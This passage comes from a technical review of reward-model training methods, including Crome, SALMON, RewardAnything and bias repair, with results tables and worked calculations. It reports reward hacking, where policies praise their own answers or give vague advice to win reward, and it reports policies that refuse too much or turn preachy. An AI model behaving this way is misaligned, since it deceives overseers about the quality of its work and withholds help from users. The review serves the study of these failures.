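A ratio near 1 means the model would have been about as likely to write the response unprompted. RLCD, the opposed-prompt method, shifts both responses away from what the model would write unprompted, while RMBoost shifts only the second. RMBoost's measured median ratio was indeed closer to 1.

They trained four small reward models on three datasets and measured how often each agreed with held-out preference labels. When the synthetic pairs were added to the real training data, RMBoost's gave the highest accuracy of the four synthetic methods tested in 11 of the 12 model and dataset combinations and tied with RLCD's in the other. RMBoost's lead over RLCD ranged from under 0.1 points to nearly 5. When the synthetic pairs were used alone, they were always worse than the real ones, and RMBoost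 beat RLCD in only seven of the 12 combinations, with one tie. So RMBoost's pairs seem more useful as a supplement than as a replacement, presumably because they cover differences that the real pairs lack.

In an ablation, Shen and colleagues replaced the criteria with a plain request for a good or bad response. On a question-answering dataset, the accuracy of one reward model fell from 67.97% to 63.67%, the same as with real data and no synthetic pairs. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell by less than two points. Naming the qualities to change can therefore matter a good deal, but Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the person writing the instructions must know all the criteria beforehand.

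They also used the reward models to pick the best of nine responses. A larger model trained on the original preference data scored RMBoost's picks above those of the rival methods in 60% to 80% of comparisons. The method uses about 30% more tokens than RLCD, because the model has to read the first response before it writes the second.

### Crome: editing one attribute at a time

Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, goes furthest towards isolating attributes. It divides the attributes of a response into two kinds. Causal attributes, such as accuracy, determine how good the response is. Spurious attributes, such as length in many cases, correlate with quality in the data but don't affect it. Crome edits only the causal attributes, so nobody has to list the spurious ones.

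The method starts from about 60,000 ordinary preference pairs in a public dataset, UltraFeedback. For each question, a language model called the oracle (Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments) reads the two responses, names five attributes that matter for that question, and lists features that would strengthen or weaken each one. The oracle then rewrites the chosen response five times, making it worse on a different attribute each time, and rewrites the rejected response five times, making it better on a different attribute each time. Each rewrite forms a new pair with its original, and the version that is stronger on the changed attribute is labeled as chosen. Finally, the oracle checks whether each rewrite changed the intended attribute substantially and left the others alone.

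*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* uses the example of a request for a table showing two potential causes of global warming. The oracle names accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. To degrade accuracy, it replaces the statement that greenhouse gases trap heat with one that they make the sky brighter. To degrade format, it removes the table and keeps the text. To improve conciseness, it removes the table's header, but the check rejects that rewrite. Whether an attribute is spurious or causal can depend on the question. Formatting is a standard example of a spurious attribute, but it is causal here because the user asked for a table.

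Some rewrites change more than one attribute. The version with degraded clarity omits the explanation of how greenhouse gases cause warming, so it is also shorter and less complete, but it still passed the check.

### Tie labels for what the edit drags along

Crome's second kind of pair deals with these side effects. It consists of two responses to the same question, either an original pair or an original and its rewrite, placed under an unrelated question and labeled a tie. In one example, two answers about the themes of a seventeenth-century play appear under a question about computer cables. Neither answers the question, so the reward model should score them equally, however much they differ in length or style.

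The combined loss is

loss = −Σ log σ(Δ) + λ Σ −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

where Δ is the difference between the two scores in a pair. The first sum covers the original pairs and the single-attribute edits, and the second covers the ties. The developers set λ, the weight of the ties, to 1. (The published formula subtracts the second sum. That must be a misprint, since it would reward unequal scores.) The tie term is smallest when the scores are equal, and its slope is σ(Δ) − ½, so it pulls harder the further apart they are.

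In the linear model from earlier, suppose an edit meant to add candour also makes the answer longer, so that the difference d is (1, 1) for candour and length. One training step from zero gives both a weight of 0.50. Suppose the same pair is then placed under an unrelated question and labelled a tie. If the model counts candour only in answers that address the question, the pair now differs only in length, and one step on the tie lowers the length weight to 0.38 and leaves candour at 0.50. Repeated steps move the length weight towards zero. But if the model counts phrases of doubt wherever they appear, the difference is still (1, 1), and one step on the tie lowers both weights to 0.27, which weakens the intended preference for candour as well.

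A tie under an unrelated question can also leave the reward model with a preference for bullet points. The developers explain that the tie teaches the model to reward bullet points only when the content is relevant. A model that did this would satisfy every tie and still prefer bullet points in every relevant answer.

Finally, Crome filters the new pairs using a reward model trained on the original data. The model predicts each label, and Crome keeps a pair only if the prediction is more than 0.2 from the target. It therefore keeps an edited pair if the old model gave the correct label a probability below 80%, and a tie if the old model gave either response a probability above 70%. This concentrates training on what the old model hadn't learned. The filter probably also favors mislabelled pairs, because a failed rewrite also leaves the old model's prediction far from the label. The final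 dataset is about 3.5 times the size of the original.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The June 2025 preprint of the paper includes a theorem about why single-attribute edits should work however many spurious attributes there are. It makes five assumptions:

1. Every attribute is either present or absent.
2. The true reward depends only on causal attributes, singly or in pairs, and only a few of these terms count.
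3. The learned reward can also use spurious attributes, alone or multiplied by another attribute.
4. Changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one.
5. Every rewrite is perfect. It reverses one causal attribute, picked at random, and leaves the rest as they were.

Under these assumptions a spurious attribute is always equal within an edited pair, so its entry in d is zero and it can't explain a difference in reward. Only products of a causal and a spurious attribute can still mislead the model. The theorem covers a fitting procedure that reproduces the reward differences with the smallest possible total weight. With high probability, the distance between the fitted weights and the true ones is at most

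4√2 · R · (4/k + √(8 log(k + ℓ) / m)),

where k is the number of causal attributes, ℓ the number of spurious ones and m the number of edited pairs. R is the total size of the true weights after setting aside the largest few. The useful part is that ℓ appears only inside a logarithm. With five causal attributes, going from 100 spurious attributes to 10,000 raises the square-root term by only about 41%.

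With Crome's five attributes per question, the theorem's constants make its bound too loose to guarantee anything. The proof sets aside fewer than k/80 weights, which means none when k = 5, so R is the total of all the true weights and the bound is at least 4.5 times that total. Setting every weight to zero would give an error no larger than the total. The theorem is better read as a claim about how the error grows.

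The theorem also covers only half of the method, the edits, and leaves out the ties. If its fourth assumption held, there would be little need for ties. The developers' diagram shows some spurious attributes changing along with the causal ones, which is why they added ties. The fitting procedure in the theorem also uses the exact difference in true reward, whereas real preference data give only a label. The developers call their guarantees indicative, and the version published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, omits the proof and lists formal guarantees as future work.

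### Results on RewardBench

RewardBench pairs a better and a worse response to each prompt, and a reward model's score is the percentage of pairs it ranks correctly. The developers compared Crome with a plain reward model trained on the original pairs and with RRM, a 2024 method by Liu and colleagues that adds pairs made with responses to other questions. They trained two types of model: the usual type, which scores each response separately, and a pairwise type, which takes both responses together and predicts which is better. The table gives Crome's accuracy, with its lead over RRM in brackets.

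| Starting model and type | Average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, pairwise | 87.8 (+5.3) | 97.5 (+0.4) | 72.3 (+1.3) | 87.1 (+12.4) | 94.4 (+7.1) |
| Gemma-2-9B, scoring | 85.5 (+2.0) | 96.3 (−0.9) | 65.8 (−3.3) | 84.1 (+10.9) | 95.7 (+1.4) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pairwise | 83.2 (+1.1) | 96.4 (−0.8) | 61.7 (−3.1) | 82.2 (+7.0) | 92.3 (+1.4) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, scoring | 80.8 (+2.6) | 96.9 (−1.1) | 58.7 (−1.0) | 78.9 (+6.5) | 88.7 (+6.1) |
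| Gemma-2-2B, pairwise | 70.7 (+4.5) | 92.2 (−2.0) | 50.0 (+6.3) | 55.1 (+7.5) | 85.4 (+6.0) |
| Gemma-2-2B, scoring | 72.5 (+5.5) | 92.7 (−2.2) | 53.6 (+4.3) | 60.0 (+9.9) | 83.5 (+10.0) |

Crome has a higher average than RRM in all six comparisons, and it always leads on safety and reasoning. It trails RRM on ordinary chat in five comparisons and on Chat-Hard in three. The Chat-Hard result is more surprising, because that category includes many pairs in which the worse response looks better on the surface, and a method designed to resist spurious attributes should handle those pairs best.

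The 2026 version adds results on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, and they are just as uneven. Crome scored 65.3% on factuality, against 55.8% for RRM and 58.7% for the plain model, and it also scored highest on safety. It scored below both on mathematics and on following precise instructions.

A separate test gives the best evidence that Crome weakened a particular spurious preference, in this case for longer responses. The developers selected 761 RewardBench pairs in which the correct response was at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one. Crome ranked 83.2% of them correctly, compared with 67.7% for RRM and 63.5% for the plain model.

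Part of Crome's advantage may come from the oracle's knowledge. The developers gave RRM up to 50% more ordinary data to match the cost of Crome's rewrites, and it still averaged about 82.6%, but RRM had no help from Gemini, the oracle. They also had the oracle judge RewardBench directly, and it averaged 85.0%, about three points below the reward model trained on its rewrites. So the reward model isn't simply copying its teacher's verdicts. On safety, though, the two were almost level (87.0% and 86.3%), and when the developers used the smaller Gemma-3-27B as the oracle, the reward model scored lower on safety than its teacher. Safety is where Crome has its largest lead over RRM, and also where the oracle's knowledge could most easily explain the lead.

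### Selecting and training responses with Crome

For best-of-N sampling, the developers drew up to 32 responses from Gemma-2-9B to each of RewardBench's 2,985 prompts, and each reward model picked one. GPT-4 then compared the picks. With 4 responses per prompt, it preferred Crome's pick in 28.0% of cases and RRM's in 14.1%, and called the rest ties. With 32, the figures were 45.5% and 22.0%. The developers told GPT-4 to judge content and disregard style and length unless they affected clarity, which is close to what Crome trains for.

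The developers report that Crome lowers the rate at which harmful requests succeed on WildGuardTest, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, but it does so only relative to the other reward models. Choosing from more responses made the policy less safe with all three reward models, though Crome slowed the decline. As the number of responses increased from 2 to 32, harmful requests' success rate rose from 32.2% to 39.4% with Crome, from 32.8% to 42.1% with the plain model, and from 32.5% to 41.7% with RRM.

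Crome's labels also worked well for DPO. The developers used each reward model to label Gemma's own responses, then trained Gemma on the resulting pairs. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the model trained with Crome's labels had a length-corrected win rate of 59.9%, against 56.2% with RRM's labels and 52.4% with the plain reward model's. Without the correction, the model trained with RRM's labels was slightly ahead, and its responses were about 10% longer.

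### Edits alone and edits with ties

The developers also tried making ties by pairing a response with its paraphrase, and by rewriting the rejected response so that its content matched the chosen one while its style stayed the same. Unlike Crome's standard ties, these keep the original question, so they avoid the loophole over bullet points. However, they depend on a model to rewrite the text without changing its quality. The table shows each variant's lead over RRM on RewardBench, in percentage points, for the pairwise Gemma-2-9B model.

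| Added to the original pairs | Average | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-attribute edits only | +3.5 | −7.0 | +13.5 | +7.0 |
| Edits, ties under unrelated questions | +5.4 | +0.7 | +13.2 | +7.2 |
| Edits, paraphrase ties | +3.3 | −7.6 | +13.6 | +6.8 |
| Edits, matched-content ties | +3.4 | −5.3 | +13.8 | +4.5 |
| Edits, unrelated-question and matched-content ties | +4.6 | −1.1 | +13.4 | +5.7 |

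In the developers' figures, paraphrase ties and matched-content ties both gave a slightly lower average than the edits alone, although they write that every kind of tie was an improvement. On reWordBench, which tests reward models on superficially altered text, the unrelated-question ties were the ones that did worse than the edits alone.

Crome's edits, which change one causal attribute at a time, produced the whole gain in safety and nearly all of the gain in reasoning. On Chat-Hard, which tests responses that look better than they are, the edits alone gave a score of about 65%, only one or two points above the plain reward model's. Crome also shows the reward model responses under unrelated questions, as RRM does, and labels them as ties. Adding these ties raised the Chat-Hard score by 7.7 points and changed little else.

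## Stating the attribute as a written principle that the reward model reads

Every method described so far builds a preference into the reward model during training. A developer who trains a reward model to prefer candid medical answers, and later wants more assertive answers for a debating tutor, has to make new pairs and train again. The developer can instead train a reward model that reads the attribute as a written principle, along with the prompt and the response. Whoever uses the reward model can then choose or change the attribute without new training data.

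For this to work, training has to make the score depend on the principle. Take two medical answers that differ only in candour, and use them twice, under opposite principles. Let p be 1 when the principle asks for candour and −1 when it asks for a confident tone, and let the score be

r = a · candour + b · p · candour.

Under the first principle, the label favors the candid answer, and the within-pair difference in the two terms is (1, 1). Under the second, it favors the confident answer, and the difference is (−1, 1). Starting from zero with a step size of 1, one training step on each moves the weights (a, b) to (0.50, 0.50) and then to (0, 1). Because a is now zero, the model has no fixed preference for or against candor and gives the higher score to whichever answer fits the principle. A reward model that could not read the principle would have only a, and the opposite labels would keep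 pushing it back toward zero.

A real reward model reads a sentence rather than a number. This makes the task harder, but a language model can already roughly interpret a principle such as "admit what you don't know", so after training on enough principles it may be able to apply one that no training pair illustrated.

### Constitutional AI: principles that only produce labels

Anthropic's early work used written principles without showing them to the reward model. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without having people label harmful answers. They had a model criticize and revise its own answers to provocative prompts, using a randomly drawn principle each time, and fine-tuned a model on the revisions. The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each prompt. A feedback model labelled each pair, as in RLAIF, by answering one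 of 16 principles written as questions. One of these was which answer a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

The reward model learned from 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. Its input was only the conversation and the response, so it learned a blend of the 16 principles. Bai and colleagues found that this blend made the reward model more robust than using one principle for every label, but it also meant that nobody could strengthen or remove an individual principle afterwards.

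When Bai and colleagues trained the policy for too long, it became harsh with people who asked harmful questions, or added stock phrases telling them that they were valued and cared for. They rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory and overreacting answers, and the behaviour seemed to improve. But rewriting a principle doesn't change an existing reward model trained on the feedback model's labels, so the feedback model has to label the pairs again, and the developers have to train a new reward model and then a new policy. This is still much cheaper than collecting new human judgements, which was one of Bai and colleagues' reasons for the method.

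*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) varied the principles, using some that targeted particular problem traits and one general principle about doing what is best for humanity. There too, the principles served only to label the pairs.

### SALMON: labels that change with the principle

SALMON, the system from Sun and colleagues, starts in much the same way. The initial policy writes two responses to a prompt, then judges them separately on each of ten principles, such as being concise, ethical or specific. The score for a principle is the difference between the log probabilities of answering "A" and "B". This difference is averaged over both orders of presentation because language models tend to favor one position.

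In the next step, which is new, Sun and colleagues write a negative version of every principle. For each training example, they draw a few principles at random, negate some of them, and take the label from whichever principle shows the largest gap between the two responses. The reward model reads the prompt, the response and all the drawn principles, and learns to give a higher score to the response labelled as better.

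Their own example uses three principles, with Ethical negated. The last two columns show the gaps before and after the negation.

| Principle | Response A | Response B | Gap, none negated | Gap, Ethical negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 2 | 1 | A by 1 | A by 1 |
| Ethical | 3 | 5 | B by 2 | A by 2 |
| Specific | 6 | 5 | A by 1 | A by 1 |
| Label | | | B preferred | A preferred |

The ethical attribute has the largest gap either way, so negating it reverses the label. The responses are the same in both cases, so the reversal can only come from one sentence in the guidelines. This pattern raised b and left a at zero in the calculation above.

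The rule for choosing the label is crude because it uses only one principle. Without the negation, A and B both total 11 points, yet the rule picks B. A reward model trained this way learns to follow the principle on which two responses differ most, which may not be how a user wants to balance three principles. The negations are also not always true opposites. The negative version of Concise describes a response that avoids addressing the question directly, which is evasive rather than long.

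During reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues drew three principles for each prompt from a second, overlapping list of 14. They could also swap in a different list to pursue a different aim. One such list, about honesty, included a principle that the AI should state its level of uncertainty when it is unsure. Twenty to fifty training steps with that list raised LLaMA-2-70B's honesty score on a multiple-choice test slightly, from 77% to 80%. When the same reward model read helpfulness principles instead, the score stayed at 77%.

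### Three bad habits and a principle against each

In early experiments, Sun and colleagues noticed three habits by which the policy gained reward without improving:

- It gave general advice and avoided offering a concrete solution.
- It praised its own answer.
- It taught too much, for instance by adding a similar worked example after solving a mathematics problem.

They added a prohibition against each of the three habits to the principles that the reward model read. The one against self-praise tells the AI to avoid commenting on its own response. They report that all three prohibitions worked well without new preference data or retraining the reward model, but they measured the effect on the reward model only for self-praise.

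For that test, they took pairs from HH-RLHF's helpfulness data and added a few sentences to one response in each pair, calling it helpful, accurate, safe and detailed. They do not say which response received the praise, but the results make sense only if it was the worse one. The table shows the percentage of pairs that the reward model ranked correctly.

| What the reward model read | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | Helpfulness pairs with self-praise |
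|---|---|---|---|
| No principles (an ordinary reward model) | 71.8 | 70.3 | 56.3 |
| Helpfulness principles | 72.1 | 64.1 | 17.3 |
| Safety principles | 59.2 | 71.2 | 15.0 |
| Principles against the bad habits | 69.8 | 66.9 | 89.8 |

Adding one prohibition turned a nearly complete failure into 89.8% accuracy. This is higher than the accuracy on unaltered pairs, so the model was penalizing the praise rather than just ignoring it, which helped it choose the right answer.

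The 17.3% means that, before the correction, the model that read principles was far easier to fool than the ordinary one, probably because the praise repeats the vocabulary of the principles. A model trained to check whether a response is accurate and specific may give credit to a response that claims to be both.

The first two columns show the effect of choosing the attribute. With helpfulness principles, the model matched the ordinary reward model on helpfulness and lost about six points on harmlessness. With safety principles, it matched the ordinary model on harmlessness and lost over twelve points on helpfulness. So the principles steered the scores, but they made the model worse at the other attribute without making it noticeably better at the chosen one. Sun and colleagues also gave the policy a bonus for longer answers, outside the reward model, so the written principles were not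 the only influence on its behaviour.

### RewardAnything: principles that training never included

*SALMON* did not systematically test whether its reward model could follow principles that were not in its training data. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) designed its experiment to test this. It used 200 handwritten principles covering content, structure, tone, logic and style. One favors clear, concise language without jargon. The experiment used 150 principles for training and kept the other 50 for the test.

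For each combination of prompt and principle, language models tried to write responses that followed the principle, and four strong models scored and ranked the responses. An algorithm then kept the longest ranking in which at least three of the four judges supported every pairwise preference. The training set had about 4,000 rankings, equivalent to 173,000 pairs. For the test set, two people checked each ranking, and Yu and colleagues kept only the 1,002 that both accepted, or about 31,800 pairs.

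RewardAnything is a version of Qwen3-8B that writes out its reasoning and then scores a group of responses together. It was trained with reinforcement learning to match the consensus ranking, with the largest penalties for reversing the order of two responses far apart in quality.

Yu and colleagues also tested RewardAnything on RM-Bench, whose hard pairs set a short correct response against a detailed, well-formatted wrong one. They gave every model a principle that put factual accuracy ahead of presentation and length. They reported an average of 86.4% for RewardAnything, but Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, point out that this averages over samples, whereas RM-Bench averages over its four domains. The table uses the domain average, which is 83.1%. All figures are per cent correct.

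| Model | Unseen principles | RM-Bench, domain average | RM-Bench, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardAnything (8B) | 81.9 | 83.1 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 71.3 | 71.3 | 74.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5 | 77.0 | 69.5 |
| FsfairX (ordinary reward model) | 71.4 | 69.4 | 52.8 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B (ordinary reward model) | 64.8 | 69.6 | 49.4 |
| Skywork 8B (ordinary reward model) | 63.0 | 70.2 | 52.6 |

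The lead over the ordinary reward models is large on both tests. On the hard pairs, more than half of that lead existed before training, since Qwen3-8B already beat those models by over 20 points. Apparently, a general language model that reads an instruction to disregard style largely does so.

Only part of the 81.9% accuracy comes from reading the principle. Yu and colleagues also trained and tested a version without the principles, and it still ranked 67.4% of the test pairs correctly. The response that better follows an unseen principle is often just a better response, and a model can recognize that without knowing the principle. Reading the principle adds about 14 points, which is a real gain on principles the model had never seen, but much smaller than the 32 points between 81.9% and chance. The test principles also came from the same handwritten collection as the training principles,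 and the same four judges ranked the responses for both sets. GPT-4.1 was one of those judges, which raises its own score and that of a model trained to agree with it.

Training such a model with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, which Yu and colleagues compare to SALMON's approach, gave 62.3%, worse than no training. They suspect the fine-tuned model memorized the training data. Turning off the finished model's written reasoning during use lowered its score to 73.9%.

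The wording of the principle also matters. On RM-Bench, principles written as structured rules with clearly ranked aims gave better results than vague ones. Some of the skill that used to go into collecting pairs therefore goes into writing the principle.

### Changing the guideline and keeping the response

Safety rules differ between products, so they are an obvious use for a reward model that reads its instructions. A game developer may allow graphic fights but no severed limbs, while a language-learning service may allow neither. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) train a model based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to read a safety configuration, which is a list of categories with a written guideline for each. The model then labels a response safe or unsafe and scores it.

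The developers create the training data by altering the configuration and leaving real conversations unchanged. The first kind of alteration changes the categories. For each conversation, a language model invents one category that the response would violate and one that it would not. The developers insert these, or leave them out, and delete some of the existing categories at random. The label is "unsafe" if the response violates any category in the final list.

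The second kind changes the strictness of a guideline. A language model lists types of violation within a category, such as violence, and orders them by severity. It then writes guidelines that forbid only the worst type, the worst two, and so on. Because these rewrites often don't have the intended effect, Jiang and colleagues test them with a classifier. They keep a pair of guidelines only if they are 95% confident that the stricter one catches more than 95% of what the lenient one catches. Of 100 surviving pairs checked by hand, 85 had the intended order.

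The loss compares one response with itself under the two guidelines:

loss = −log σ(s(lenient) − s(strict)),

where s is the logarithm of the odds that the model calls the response safe. (The published formula has the two terms the other way round, which must be a misprint, since it would reward the model for finding a response safer under the stricter rule.) Because the response is the same on both sides, none of its spurious attributes can explain the label, which Crome could only approach by careful rewriting. The two guidelines may still differ in incidental ways, such as their own length.

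Jiang and colleagues tested the model on two sets of safety configurations it had not trained on. The figures are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | CoSApien | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Configurable reward model | 0.946 | 0.758 |
| The same, without the category changes | 0.815 | 0.692 |
| The same, without category or strictness changes | 0.824 | 0.668 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before training | 0.814 | 0.734 |
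| LlamaGuard-3-8B (fixed safety categories) | 0.840 | 0.131 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.869 | 0.382 |

The category changes account for the whole improvement on unseen configurations. Without them, the trained model was no better than the original Llama on CoSApien and worse on DynaBench, presumably because it had overfit to one set of rules. Even with them, the gain over the original Llama on DynaBench is small. Jiang and colleagues credit the strictness changes mainly with better-calibrated scores and a better ordering of violations by severity. CoSApien has only 200 prompts, so its scores are not precise to three decimal places.

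They then used the model to train policies for five settings, including an Arab book publisher and a public prosecutor's office, with two training methods. These policies had the best combined score for safety and helpfulness in all ten cases. With online reinforcement learning, though, the improvement came from helpfulness. In the publisher's case, the policy scored 0.77 for safety and 4.75 for helpfulness, compared with 0.92 and 3.80 when the original Llama supplied the reward. Jiang and colleagues argue that the original Llama made the policy refuse too much. They did not study whether a policy could learn to follow a guideline's wording while defeating its purpose.

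### Following a stated principle and noticing a missing one

All these tests give the reward model a principle and measure whether the model can apply it. They don't measure whether the model can recognize that candour matters when the designer has forgotten to mention it, which is what that designer needs.

In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues tested what their model does when a rule is absent. With a category in the configuration, the model called 84% of the responses that violated it unsafe. The rate fell only to about 72% when they deleted the category, but to about 14% when they replaced it with a rule that explicitly allowed the content. The model therefore follows explicit rules well but largely disregards omissions, falling back on the safety norms it learned in training. This fallback helps a designer who forgot a common rule, but not one who removed it on purpose. It also gives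 no protection where training instilled no norm or the wrong one, so the original problem of the untested attribute remains.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures the two abilities separately. It has 1,147 pairs, chosen so that many of the worse responses look better on the surface. Human annotators wrote a rubric for each prompt, usually four to six yes-or-no questions, without seeing the responses. Many of the questions concern things the prompt implies but does not mention. For example, an explanation of blockchain for someone's grandparents should avoid jargon, and a walking tour for elderly people should include places to rest.

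Most ordinary reward models and judges ranked between 40% and 50% of these pairs correctly, no better than guessing. Systems that first wrote their own rubric and then applied it reached about 58%. Replacing the model's own rubric with the human one raised accuracy by 27 points. More compute at test time kept improving results with human rubrics but soon stopped helping with the models' own. So the models were much better at applying good criteria than at thinking of them, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that rubric quality is the bottleneck. If anything, their test understates the difficulty for a designer, since it includes only criteria that a human annotator thought of.

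Developers have begun to take principles from sources other than the designer. Wang and colleagues, at NVIDIA, extracted theirs from written comments that more than 7,000 people had made on model responses. They ended up with 1,414 distinct principles, a much broader list than RewardAnything's 200. A response either satisfies a principle or doesn't, and a user can choose among the principles when using the reward model. To avoid misreadings and eccentric opinions, Wang and colleagues kept a principle only if every other annotator of the same response had raised something similar, so a fault that only one careful reader noticed would be dropped. This filter accounted for most of the reduction from about 1.2 million extracted principles to 100,000.

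A user who can recognize an attribute but struggles to describe it could supply examples instead. The reward model in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) reads a set of example preferences when it is used. The paper reverses a growing share of those examples and checks whether the model's preferences on new pairs shift in proportion. Like training pairs, the examples can't test an attribute unless it differs within at least some of them.

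*AdaPRA* (2026) describes a model that judges long data-science tasks and can revise the rubric it receives, which is closer to detecting a gap in the rubric. For SALMON, by contrast, Sun and colleagues had to see the policy producing self-praise before they could write a rule against it.

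## Finding a reward model's faults first and building pairs against them

Sun and colleagues' rule against self-praise suggests a more general method, which is to test a reward model, find what it wrongly rewards or ignores, and build pairs only for those attributes. The update rule supports this approach because, for the same difference d, a pair that the model ranks wrongly by two points moves the weights almost 19 times as far as one that it already ranks correctly by three. Pairs built without testing may mostly be ones the model already ranks correctly.

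*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured five high-quality reward models and found that biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted despite earlier work on them. It also found new biases, including a preference for the styles of particular language models.

### Measuring five biases

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested reward models for five biases: length (padding), structure (list formatting), jargon (unneeded technical terms), sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones). They used 100 queries for each bias. The queries for length, structure and jargon came from real users. A language model wrote the sycophancy queries, which express an opinion. The vagueness queries were research questions about language processing, which call for specific answers.

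GPT-4o answered each query and rewrote the answer twice, first to add the bias and then to remove it, so that both versions in the test pair were rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves, because judging them required expertise.

They define two measures:

- **Skew** is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the biased version the higher score.
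- **Miscalibration** is the share of pairs in which the reward model's preference differs from the human majority's.

Ideally, miscalibration is zero and skew equals the rate at which people choose the biased version. A matching skew is not enough, because the model and the people may choose the biased version equally often but in different pairs.

The researchers tested four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data. On average, the models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon in 47.5%, compared with 20.9%. Models and people both preferred lists well over half the time, at about the same rate.

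The training data could explain only part of this. When just one response in a training pair contained jargon, annotators chose that response 54.4% of the time, a slight imbalance. In the test pairs, the presence of a bias had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. The reward models had apparently learned strong preferences from weak patterns in the data.

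### Adding the fault to the rejected response

To repair the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for training pairs in which neither response showed a given bias. GPT-4o then rewrote the rejected response to add the bias, and the chosen response stayed the same. They made 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each bias. For structure and jargon, they also added 250 ordinary examples to keep the data closer to normal conversations. They fine-tuned the reward models on each set separately.

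Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The table shows the change for each bias in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Bias | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
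| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

The gains on vagueness and jargon are large, although the researchers' own judgements set the standard for vagueness. Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Those rises could be due to chance, as could the fall for length. (The intervals treat the results before and after the repair as independent samples. Since the same pairs served both times, the true uncertainty is probably smaller.)

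### Why two biases may have got worse

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two rises to overcorrection. Before the repair, the reward models preferred sycophantic answers less often than people did, and preferred lists about as often. The new pairs lowered both rates, which moved them away from the human rates.

This can happen even if every label is correct. A good answer in prose may well deserve to beat a poor answer with a list. But if lists appear only in rejected responses, every training step lowers the weight on lists, and nothing in the constructed pairs stops the weight at the level people prefer. A few pairs in which the better response has the list would help.

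The initial test had shown that the reward models did not overrate lists, so a developer following its results would not have built pairs for structure. Bharadwaj and colleagues came close to this approach in a further run, which pooled 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness, the three biases on which separate training had helped. Skew fell to 45.2% for length and to about 23% for jargon, close to the human rate of 20.9%. Miscalibration fell on all three, but the RewardBench score also fell by about 0.9%.

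Whether the sycophancy result is a failure depends on the goal. Miscalibration is measured by taking the annotators' majority choice as correct, and the annotators chose the flattering version about half the time. A developer who considers flattery a fault may want a reward model that favors the flattering version less often than annotators do.

### What else differs within these pairs

The repaired pairs keep every difference that the chosen and rejected responses already had, so they do not isolate the bias. Suppose a reward model has a weight of 1.41 on accuracy and an unwanted weight of 0.3 on jargon. The chosen response is accurate, the rejected one is not, and the repair adds jargon to the rejected one. The difference d for accuracy and jargon is (1, −1), and the chosen response already scores 1.41 − 0.3 = 1.11 points higher. One training step lowers the jargon weight by 0.25 but also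 raises the accuracy weight by 0.25.

A pair made of the same response with and without the jargon would have a difference of (0, −1). The model wrongly scores the version with jargon 0.3 points higher, so the same step would lower the jargon weight by 0.57 and leave the accuracy weight unchanged.

Labels in Bharadwaj and colleagues' design are less likely to be wrong, because the chosen response was already better and adding a fault to the other one rarely changes that. When a pair differs only in the attribute, its label depends on judging that attribute correctly. For example, labels that always favored prose over lists would contradict most people's preferences.

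In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the same repair and add a filter that checks whether the chosen response is still better in substance. To find the faults automatically, they have a language model propose reasons why one response outscored another. They then test each reason by adding the behaviour it describes to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. A reason passes if both edits move the scores as predicted.

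As a control, they also trained the reward models on the same amount of ordinary preference data. On RewardHackBench, which tests whether superficial tricks mislead reward models, the repair raised the score of the reward model RM-Mistral-7B from 70.2% to 78.7%. The ordinary data raised it to 76.2%, so only 2.5 of the 8.5 points can be credited to targeting the faults. A stronger reward model gained about one point from the repair and 0.6 from ordinary data. Bharadwaj and colleagues report no such comparison, so more training of any sort might explain part of their gains too.

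One of the six faults that He and colleagues found in RM-Mistral-7B was that it gave higher scores to answers with precise uncertainty ranges, which can make an answer look better calibrated than it is. Their repair puts such ranges only in rejected responses. This reverses the candour pair from the medical example, and it could easily teach a reward model to penalise honest statements of doubt too.

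### REFORM: searching with the reward model itself

Faults can also be specific to one reward model and hard to identify in advance. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, which uses the reward model's own scores to find responses it misjudges. A useful failure is a clearly good response that the reward model scores low or a clearly bad one that it scores high.

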